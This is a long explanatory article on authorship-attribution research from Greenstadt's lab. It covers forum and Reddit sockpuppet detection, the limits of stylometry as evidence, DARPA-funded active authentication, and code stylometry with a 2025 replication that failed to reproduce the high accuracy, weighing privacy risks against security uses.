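In December 2012 Afroz, Caliskan Islam and colleagues presented early results from the forums in *Stylometry and Online Underground Markets*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress. In *Linguistics identifies anonymous users*, Pauli (2013) reported that Afroz acknowledged the work's appeal to law enforcement but said "We aren't trying to identify users". Afroz said the aim was to show users "that this is possible".

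Some of what the researchers did fits this reply. They printed only the first three letters of usernames, and they ended the 2014 paper by calling for better tools for people who don't want others to link their pseudonyms. But they also released the code, and they wrote in that paper that their research could help identify known cybercriminals who change identities, which goes beyond warning users.

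Afroz's reply about the researchers' intentions is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but it doesn't remove the danger that other people will misuse the method. Afroz and colleagues noted that it could find multiple identities on "non-malicious platforms", and they had tested it on ordinary bloggers. In a talk abstract, *Using Stylometry to Attribute Programmers and Writers*, Greenstadt (2017) also described using it to match blogs with Twitter feeds and Reddit comments. The same calculation could link the identities that the human rights worker kept separate on Tor. A warning helps only people who can act on it, and Anonymouth was too hard for most people to use.

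### Recognizing abusers who come back

Someone banned from a website for harassment may return the next day with a new account. Moderators could use authorship verification to assess whether the same person wrote the posts from both accounts. Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt (2022) tested this in *Using Authorship Verification to Mitigate Abuse in Online Communities*, with comments by 46,465 users of the discussion site Reddit.

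The researchers converted each user's comments on a subreddit into a row of features, X. To compare two sets of comments, A and B, they took the absolute difference between the rows, |X_A − X_B|, where a small value means the two sets are similar on that feature. They trained a classifier on these differences to estimate the probability that one person wrote both sets. To keep it from relying on topic, they drew same-author pairs from different subreddits and included many different-author pairs from the same subreddit. They tested it on users who were not in the training data.

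The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair of comment sets by the same author scores higher than a randomly chosen pair by different authors. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. The AUC was 0.95 with 40 comments in each set and 0.98 with more text.

Those are excellent results, but the AUC doesn't account for how rare real matches are, which affects how many of a moderator's flags are false alarms. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this by varying the proportion of real matches. At its standard threshold, the program found about 93% of them every time, but its flags became much less reliable as matches became rarer.

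| Pairs that really had one author | Flags that were right, at the standard threshold | Real matches found if 90% of flags must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 41.2% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.1% |

Weerasinghe and colleagues therefore advised against running the program on all of Reddit. They recommended it for accounts already under suspicion, for instance because of their timing or contacts. This is sensible, since a short list of suspects helps a moderator just as it helped Bob.

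One of their own demonstrations shows how easily a wide search can mislead. They looked for sockpuppets, multiple accounts that one person runs, among 7,318 users of WallStreetBets, the subreddit at the centre of the surge in GameStop's share price in January 2021. With a very strict threshold, they found 205 pairs with very similar styles, involving 3.8% of the accounts. They found nine pairs among 1,558 accounts on r/funny, involving about 1%, and none among 1,110 on r/gaming. They suggested that such coordinated trading may have involved sockpuppets.

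But most of the apparent excess on WallStreetBets comes from its size, because a larger group contains far more pairs. The WallStreetBets accounts form about 26.8 million pairs and those from r/funny about 1.2 million, so the program flagged 7.7 pairs per million on WallStreetBets and 7.4 on r/funny. At that rate, it should have flagged about five pairs on r/gaming. It flagged none, which is a little low, but these numbers are small. Reddit also had not suspended or deleted the flagged accounts noticeably more often than the others.

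They also examined 28 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for running fake accounts. The writing style within each account was inconsistent, so the researchers inferred that several people had shared each account. That is plausible, but copying text from elsewhere could also make the style inconsistent.

None of these tests included people who were trying to evade the program. Weerasinghe and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that disguise can itself be detected, but that is a weak safeguard because the detector has done poorly against skilled imitators.

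### Stylometry as evidence

From early on, the laboratory advised caution about using stylometry as evidence. Boing Boing reported in December 2011 that Afroz and Brennan, while presenting Anonymouth, suggested that style shouldn't count as identifying evidence where deception is possible. In the 2012 paper on disguise, Brennan and colleagues advised against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases that require high certainty, unless the chance that the author changed their style is negligible.

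That advice rules out many of the cases people care about most, since whoever is behind a threat, leak or hoax usually has a reason to hide. It may even overstate how reliable the methods are in the remaining cases. Brennan and colleagues thought the methods performed well when writers weren't disguising their style, but the later replication's control group and the results across different websites show that accuracy can fall sharply even then.

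Greenstadt was similarly cautious in September 2018 about the anonymous New York Times piece on the Trump administration. The piece used the unusual word "lodestar", which Vice President Mike Pence had used several times. In Global News' *What forensic linguists say about the mystery author of New York Times op-ed* (2018), Greenstadt's first instinct was that the word was "a red herring", because it seemed too deliberate. Greenstadt thought language analysis could "contribute to the picture" but said that "by itself, I'd be concerned to use it." In 2020 Miles Taylor, a former Department of Homeland Security official, said that he, not Pence, had written the piece, though that doesn't prove he planted the word.

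Juola was more confident in the same report. "The science is very good," Juola said, adding that it was "not quite DNA" but that some scientists considered it the second most accurate form of forensic identification. Juola had testified in about 15 trials and had helped to identify J.K. Rowling in 2013 as the author of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. Juola spent about an hour comparing it with two of Rowling's books and six other novels, and Rowling admitted writing it a couple of days later.

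The Rowling case was much easier than the newspaper article. Juola had a tip naming a suspect, whole novels to analyze and other novels to compare them with. The article was a single short, edited piece with perhaps 50 possible authors. Success with Rowling is good evidence that stylometry can confirm a well-founded suspicion, but it doesn't justify the comparison with DNA. For a short text whose author may be hiding, the evidence better supports Greenstadt's position.

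### Deepfakes, propaganda and deceptive advertisements

Greenstadt's more recent work on deception focuses less on who wrote something. dblp lists *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, a 2023 paper by Greenstadt and seven others about realistic fake recordings of people. The question has dated quickly because companies have since released apps that generate video and speech from a typed request.

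In 2024 Greenstadt and Julia Jose, a doctoral student, tested whether language models could recognize six propaganda techniques in news articles. According to NYU Tandon, an older, specialized system outperformed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on all six. The three language models did fairly well on name-calling and emotionally loaded language but worse on appeals to fear and patriotism. Greenstadt said that "for now, human discernment remains crucial". Those models are several generations old by late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

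By 2026 Greenstadt was helping to use language models against deception. Researchers at NYU and Radboud University in the Netherlands built AdLens, which searches Google's public archive of advertisements for deceptive software ads. According to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*, a low-cost search first picks out ads that resemble known scams. Small language models then examine the text and images of those ads, which costs far less than analyzing every ad in detail.

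Among nearly 189,000 ad versions, the team found 3,346 that made false or unrealistic promises, 258 that hid the advertiser or the product, and 238 with fake warnings, such as claims that the user's device had a virus. Together, these ads appeared on screens more than 100 million times in European markets, though the researchers can't tell how many people lost money or installed malware. In one case, Google removed an ad linked to a malware operation but left up 41 others that led to the same website. AdLens can expose this kind of fraud without identifying private individuals, because it examines the claims in public ads.

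## How does military-funded identification research fit with the case for anonymity?

The US military, which has an interest in identifying people, funded part of Greenstadt's research. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work on both recognizing people by their style and avoiding recognition.

### Who paid for what

As a junior professor, Greenstadt joined the DARPA Computer Science Study Group, which introduced 12 academics to the Defense Department's practices and problems and offered them up to three years of research funding. In the Harvard SEAS interview, Greenstadt named this as the proudest accomplishment since the doctorate, and said the programme had helped to build up the laboratory and had been a chance to "serve my country".

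The 2012 paper on evading stylometry acknowledges support from DARPA and the chip maker Intel. From June 2012 to October 2013, DARPA also funded an identification research project under its Active Authentication programme, which looked for ways to keep checking who is using a computer. Drexel University's *Research project profile* names Greenstadt as principal investigator of the $699,379 project. Patrick Juola co-wrote the final report on the contract (FA8750-12-C-0212), *Active Authentication Linguistic Modalities* (Drexel University, 2013), which lists the Air Force Research Laboratory as sponsor.

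Aylin Caliskan-Islam, a doctoral student in Greenstadt's laboratory, spent a summer at the US Army Research Laboratory developing the method for identifying programmers, according to Technical.ly. Two Army researchers co-authored the resulting paper.

Greenstadt has warned about the dangers of identification research, but she does not appear to have publicly defended taking military money for it. The remark about serving the country was about the study group, so it is not a defence of the later projects.

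### How active authentication works

Active authentication continuously checks that the person using a device is its authorised user, based on behaviour such as typing and writing style. It could catch a colleague who sits down at an unlocked computer, which a password entered at login can't do. The authorised user has already given their name, so verifying their identity is different from unmasking an anonymous author.

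Fridman, Stolerman and colleagues (2013) describe the laboratory's system in *Decision Fusion for Multimodal Active Authentication*. It works in four steps:

1. Software records the user's keystrokes, mouse movements and web browsing.
2. Separate classifiers analyze each kind of behaviour over the last 10 to 30 minutes. Two measure how long the user holds down a key and how long they pause before the next, three measure the direction and curve of mouse movements, and one counts visits to 20 popular websites. Four more analyze writing style, using different amounts of text.
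3. Each classifier *i* gives a verdict, *u*ᵢ, which is 1 for the authorised user and −1 for an intruder.
4. A formula combines the verdicts, giving more weight to those that are less likely to be wrong.

The formula is the Chair-Varshney rule, which two engineers published in 1986. The system accepts the user if

*a*₀ + Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ > 0

and otherwise reports an intruder. The weight *a*ᵢ depends on two error rates, which the researchers measure in advance. *M*ᵢ is how often the classifier wrongly rejects the authorised user, and *F*ᵢ is how often it wrongly accepts someone else.

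- If the verdict is "authorised", *a*ᵢ = log((1 − *M*ᵢ) ÷ *F*ᵢ).
- If the verdict is "intruder", *a*ᵢ = log((1 − *F*ᵢ) ÷ *M*ᵢ).

The starting value, *a*₀, is log(*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀), where *P*₁ is the probability, before any evidence, that the user is authorised and *P*₀ is the probability that they are not. If the two probabilities are equal, *a*₀ is zero.

Suppose two classifiers report an intruder and the third does not. The writing-style error rates below are close to those of the best stylometry classifier in the final report, and the other rates are invented.

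| Classifier | Wrongly rejects the user | Wrongly accepts an intruder | Verdict | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 20% | 20% | Intruder | −1.39 |
| Mouse | 20% | 20% | Intruder | −1.39 |
| Writing style | 32% | 3% | Authorised | +3.12 |

The total is +0.35, so the system accepts the user even though most of the classifiers classified the user as an intruder. The stylometry classifier often fails to recognize the right person but rarely accepts the wrong one, so its acceptance is strong evidence. If it had classified the user as an intruder, that result would have counted for only 1.11.

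The starting value can matter more than any of this. If only one session in 100 involves an intruder, *a*₀ is about 4.6, and the system would accept the user even if all three classifiers labeled the session an intruder's. This is another form of the base-rate problem that Bob faced. In practice nobody knows how common intruders are, so the engineers have to decide how many false alarms they will tolerate.

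The rule also assumes that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. That is doubtful for four stylometry classifiers that analyze much of the same text, so the rule probably gives their combined result too much weight.

### How well it worked

To test the system, the researchers set up an office with identical laptops and hired temporary workers for a week each. The workers wrote blog posts for six hours a day and summarized articles for another two. The main analysis covers 19 workers.

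| Classifiers in use | Wrongly accepted an intruder | Wrongly rejected the user |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| Without browsing | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| Without stylometry | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Keystrokes and mouse only | 1.02% | 1.02% |

Stylometry clearly helped. If the system made a decision every ten minutes over an eight-hour day, the full version would wrongly reject a worker about once every ten days, compared with about once every two days for the version that used only keystrokes and mouse activity.

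In a later test with 67 people, the error rate fell below 0.1% within two minutes of continuous activity. In one example, the system detected a change of user in under 30 seconds. It also kept working when the researchers assumed that an intruder could perfectly fake four of its 11 keyboard and mouse measurements.

These were closed-set tests, in which the "intruders" were other workers whose behaviour the classifiers had already learned. According to Drexel University's final report, performance "degrades significantly" with someone outside the training data. The system might therefore help an office detect intruders among its own staff, but the very low error rates don't apply to outsiders.

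*Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (Fridman, Weber and colleagues, 2015) then extended the work to phones. The researchers logged the typed text, apps, websites and location of 200 Drexel students and employees on their own Android devices for at least 30 days. After one minute of use, the system wrongly accepted 5% of intruders and wrongly rejected the owner 5% of the time. After 30 minutes, both rates were about 1%. At the 5% rate, a phone that checked every minute would wrongly reject its owner about three times per hour of use.

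Writing style contributed much less on phones than in the office. After half an hour, a system using writing style alone still accepted 16% of intruders and rejected 11% of owners. Location contributed most, although the phones recorded it only three or four times an hour on average.

That makes the results less impressive for the threat the researchers had in mind, an insider at the same organisation. They simulated an intruder with data from another participant's phone, including the places that participant had been. A real colleague who picks up a phone from its owner's desk would be where the owner usually is. The system should do better against a thief who takes the phone home.

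### What the monitoring reveals

To provide this security, the software has to monitor nearly everything a person does. The final report acknowledges that keystrokes include passwords and private messages. It suggests encrypting stored data, keeping only the features rather than the raw text, and relying on mouse movements when privacy matters most.

Keeping only the features would protect passwords but not Alice's anonymity, because Bob would need only those numbers to compare her writing with the anonymous letter. The stylometry classifiers used a variant of the Writeprints features, extracted with JStylo, the laboratory's program for identifying authors. The system also records deletions and corrected spelling mistakes, which would give Bob evidence that emails and reports lack.

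He could also use it to learn about her personality. The temporary workers took personality tests on their first morning, and the researchers tried to predict the results from what the workers typed. The final report, which Juola co-wrote, compares the program's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer.

| Characteristic | Most common answer | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 66% | 87% |
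| Introvert or extrovert | 57% | 82% |
| Level of self-esteem | 58% | 80% |

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried several methods for each characteristic and reported the best one. The program also analyzed sequences of 10 to 15 characters, which are long enough to reflect the topic. The researchers suggested that a mismatch in age or personality could reveal an intruder and give investigators a starting point. But an employer could use the same analysis for purposes unrelated to security, such as looking for staff with low self-esteem.

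A reasonable compromise may be to reserve analysis of what people write and read for highly sensitive computers. Keystroke timing and mouse movements alone were wrong only about 1% of the time. Adding stylometry and browsing mainly prevents some false alarms and catches a few more intruders, which may be worthwhile on a computer that controls weapons but is hard to justify on an ordinary office laptop.

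### Identifying programmers

Code stylometry is stylometry applied to source code or compiled programs. Some of a programmer's habits, such as indenting with spaces or tabs, show in the code's layout, but software can easily standardize those. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) therefore also analyzed the code's structure.

They did this with abstract syntax trees, diagrams that show how the parts of a program fit together. Suppose a program should return an error if a number is negative or too large. One programmer might write a single "if" with two conditions joined by "or". The tree then has an "if" at the top, an "or" below it, and the two comparisons below that. Another programmer might write two separate "if" statements, which do the same job but produce a different tree. Renaming the variables or changing the spacing doesn't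 alter either tree's shape.

The researchers counted the types of element in each tree, measured how deeply they were nested, and recorded which pairs were directly connected. The pairs were the most useful clue. The researchers combined these features with others from wording and layout to train a random forest, a classifier that picks the author predicted by the most decision trees (out of 300 here).

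The code came from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Contestants solve the same problems, so the method can't succeed just by recognizing what someone works on. With nine solutions per person, the method was right 95% of the time among 250 programmers who had solved the same nine problems, and about 94% of the time among 1,600 from different years. In a smaller test with 62 programmers, accuracy fell from 99% to 88% without the features from syntax trees.

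Compilation ought to make this much harder, because a compiler turns source code into instructions for the processor and discards comments and often variable names. But in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, a 2018 conference paper, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues used software to reconstruct approximate source code from the compiled files, then built syntax trees from it. They reported 96% accuracy with 100 programmers and 83% with 600, where guessing would be right 0.17% of the time. On code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects, accuracy was 65% with 50 programmers.

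### The 2025 replication

In *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiment and got much worse results. The original data was unavailable for privacy reasons, so they selected contestants from Google Code Jam by the same criteria.

| Compiled programs | 2018 paper | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 20 programmers | 99% | 82% |
| 100 programmers | 96% | 63% |
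| 20 programmers, with one tool restricted to actual code | not tested | 68% |

The last row reflects a problem they found in the method. One of the tools that translate compiled files into readable instructions treated stored text and other data in the file as code too. Of the 33 most important features from this tool, 29 came from material that wasn't code. Some came from the names of the original source files, which the compiler had copied into the program. In the replication's data, those names included the programmer's username, so the classifier could rely partly on the username to identify the programmer.

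This doesn't prove that the same leak produced the original 96%, since nobody outside the original team can check how the team named its files. The replication also used different contestants, and only one of the original's two methods for selecting features, because the published software lacked the other. It kept 200 features instead of 53 because accuracy was low with 53. But its results ranged from 70% to 89% even between groups of 20 programmers, which is reason enough not to rely on a single high figure.

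An accuracy of 63% among 100 people is still far better than guessing, so the program would be useful to an investigator. But it would also identify the wrong person in 37 cases out of 100, which makes it dangerous to everyone else. Ali and colleagues warn that officials may not understand how often this happens.

### Why code is hard to anonymize

A programmer could respond by disguising their code, but *I still know it's you!* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) proves that no automatic method can perfectly disguise every program against every possible attack.

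In the proof, two people write different programs that do exactly the same thing. A perfect anonymizer would have to turn both into identical code, because an attacker could use any remaining difference to tell the authors apart. Programs that do different things would stay different, since the anonymizer can't change what a program does. Anyone could then check whether two programs are equivalent by anonymizing both and comparing the results. Computer scientists proved long ago that no method can do this for all programs, so a perfect anonymizer can't exist.

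This rules out a universal guarantee, but some disguises may still work. Horlboge and colleagues also tested practical defences on contest entries by 30 programmers and GitHub projects by 81. The best was Tigress, a program that scrambles code so that people can't understand it. It reduced attribution accuracy to about the level of guessing until the researchers trained the classifiers on scrambled code. Accuracy then rose to as much as 24% on the contest entries and 8% on GitHub, compared with about 3% and 1% for guessing. Milder defences, such as standardizing the style, gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about them.

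Tigress is also a poor choice for open-source software, which other people need to read. Language models might be better, because they can rewrite code in a different style while keeping it readable. When Horlboge and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, 11% of the rewritten programs had syntax errors and another 37% crashed or behaved differently. That model is now very old, and current ones would surely make fewer mistakes, but working code could still contain clues to its author.

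The study's results for undisguised code are more reassuring. The 2015 method identified only 28% of the GitHub programmers when the researchers removed comments and layout and tested it on a project that wasn't in its training data. Code from real projects is much harder to classify than contest programs, which are short and similar.

### Who is easier to catch?

The laboratory's papers openly describe code stylometry as dual use, serving both protective and harmful ends. The 2018 paper cites DARPA's wish to track individual hackers across devices, and warns that such methods will threaten people who value privacy "at least as much as malicious actors". Drexel's publicity was more one-sided. In the university's *Dusting for Cyber Fingerprints*, Caliskan-Islam said that even a small amount of code from "a master cybercriminal" could help track them down.

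The evidence suggests the warning is closer to the truth. Malware authors often encrypt or heavily scramble their programs, which the 2018 experiments didn't cover. The paper concludes that style is unlikely to provide a "smoking gun" against these authors, though it may contribute to an investigation. Someone who makes a tool for evading censorship may publish readable source code so that users can check it, which makes the investigator's job much easier. If they have also published code under their real name, the investigator can compare it with the tool's code.

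Such people are in danger even without stylometry. Horlboge and colleagues report that more than 20 developers of anti-censorship software in China removed their projects from public sites on the same day in November 2023, probably under pressure. The researchers knew of no case in which a government had used automated attribution.

Greenstadt and Caliskan presented the work at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2018. Drexel University's *Even Anonymous Coders Leave Fingerprints* (2018) announced a WIRED article about it. The WIRED reporter pointed out that the methods could help trace malware authors, but that an authoritarian government could also use them against people who build a tool for getting around censorship. Greenstadt thought the findings were a reason for concern, but hoped they wouldn't stop people from contributing code publicly.

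That hope is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice. For programmers who need to stay anonymous, it recommends having no public repositories, never releasing several programs under one identity, and varying their style and programming language. Few people could follow all of it and still take part in open-source software. Given the later results, most contributors have little reason to try. A programmer who could go to prison for their work should take the advice more seriously, and above all should avoid publishing similar code under their own name.
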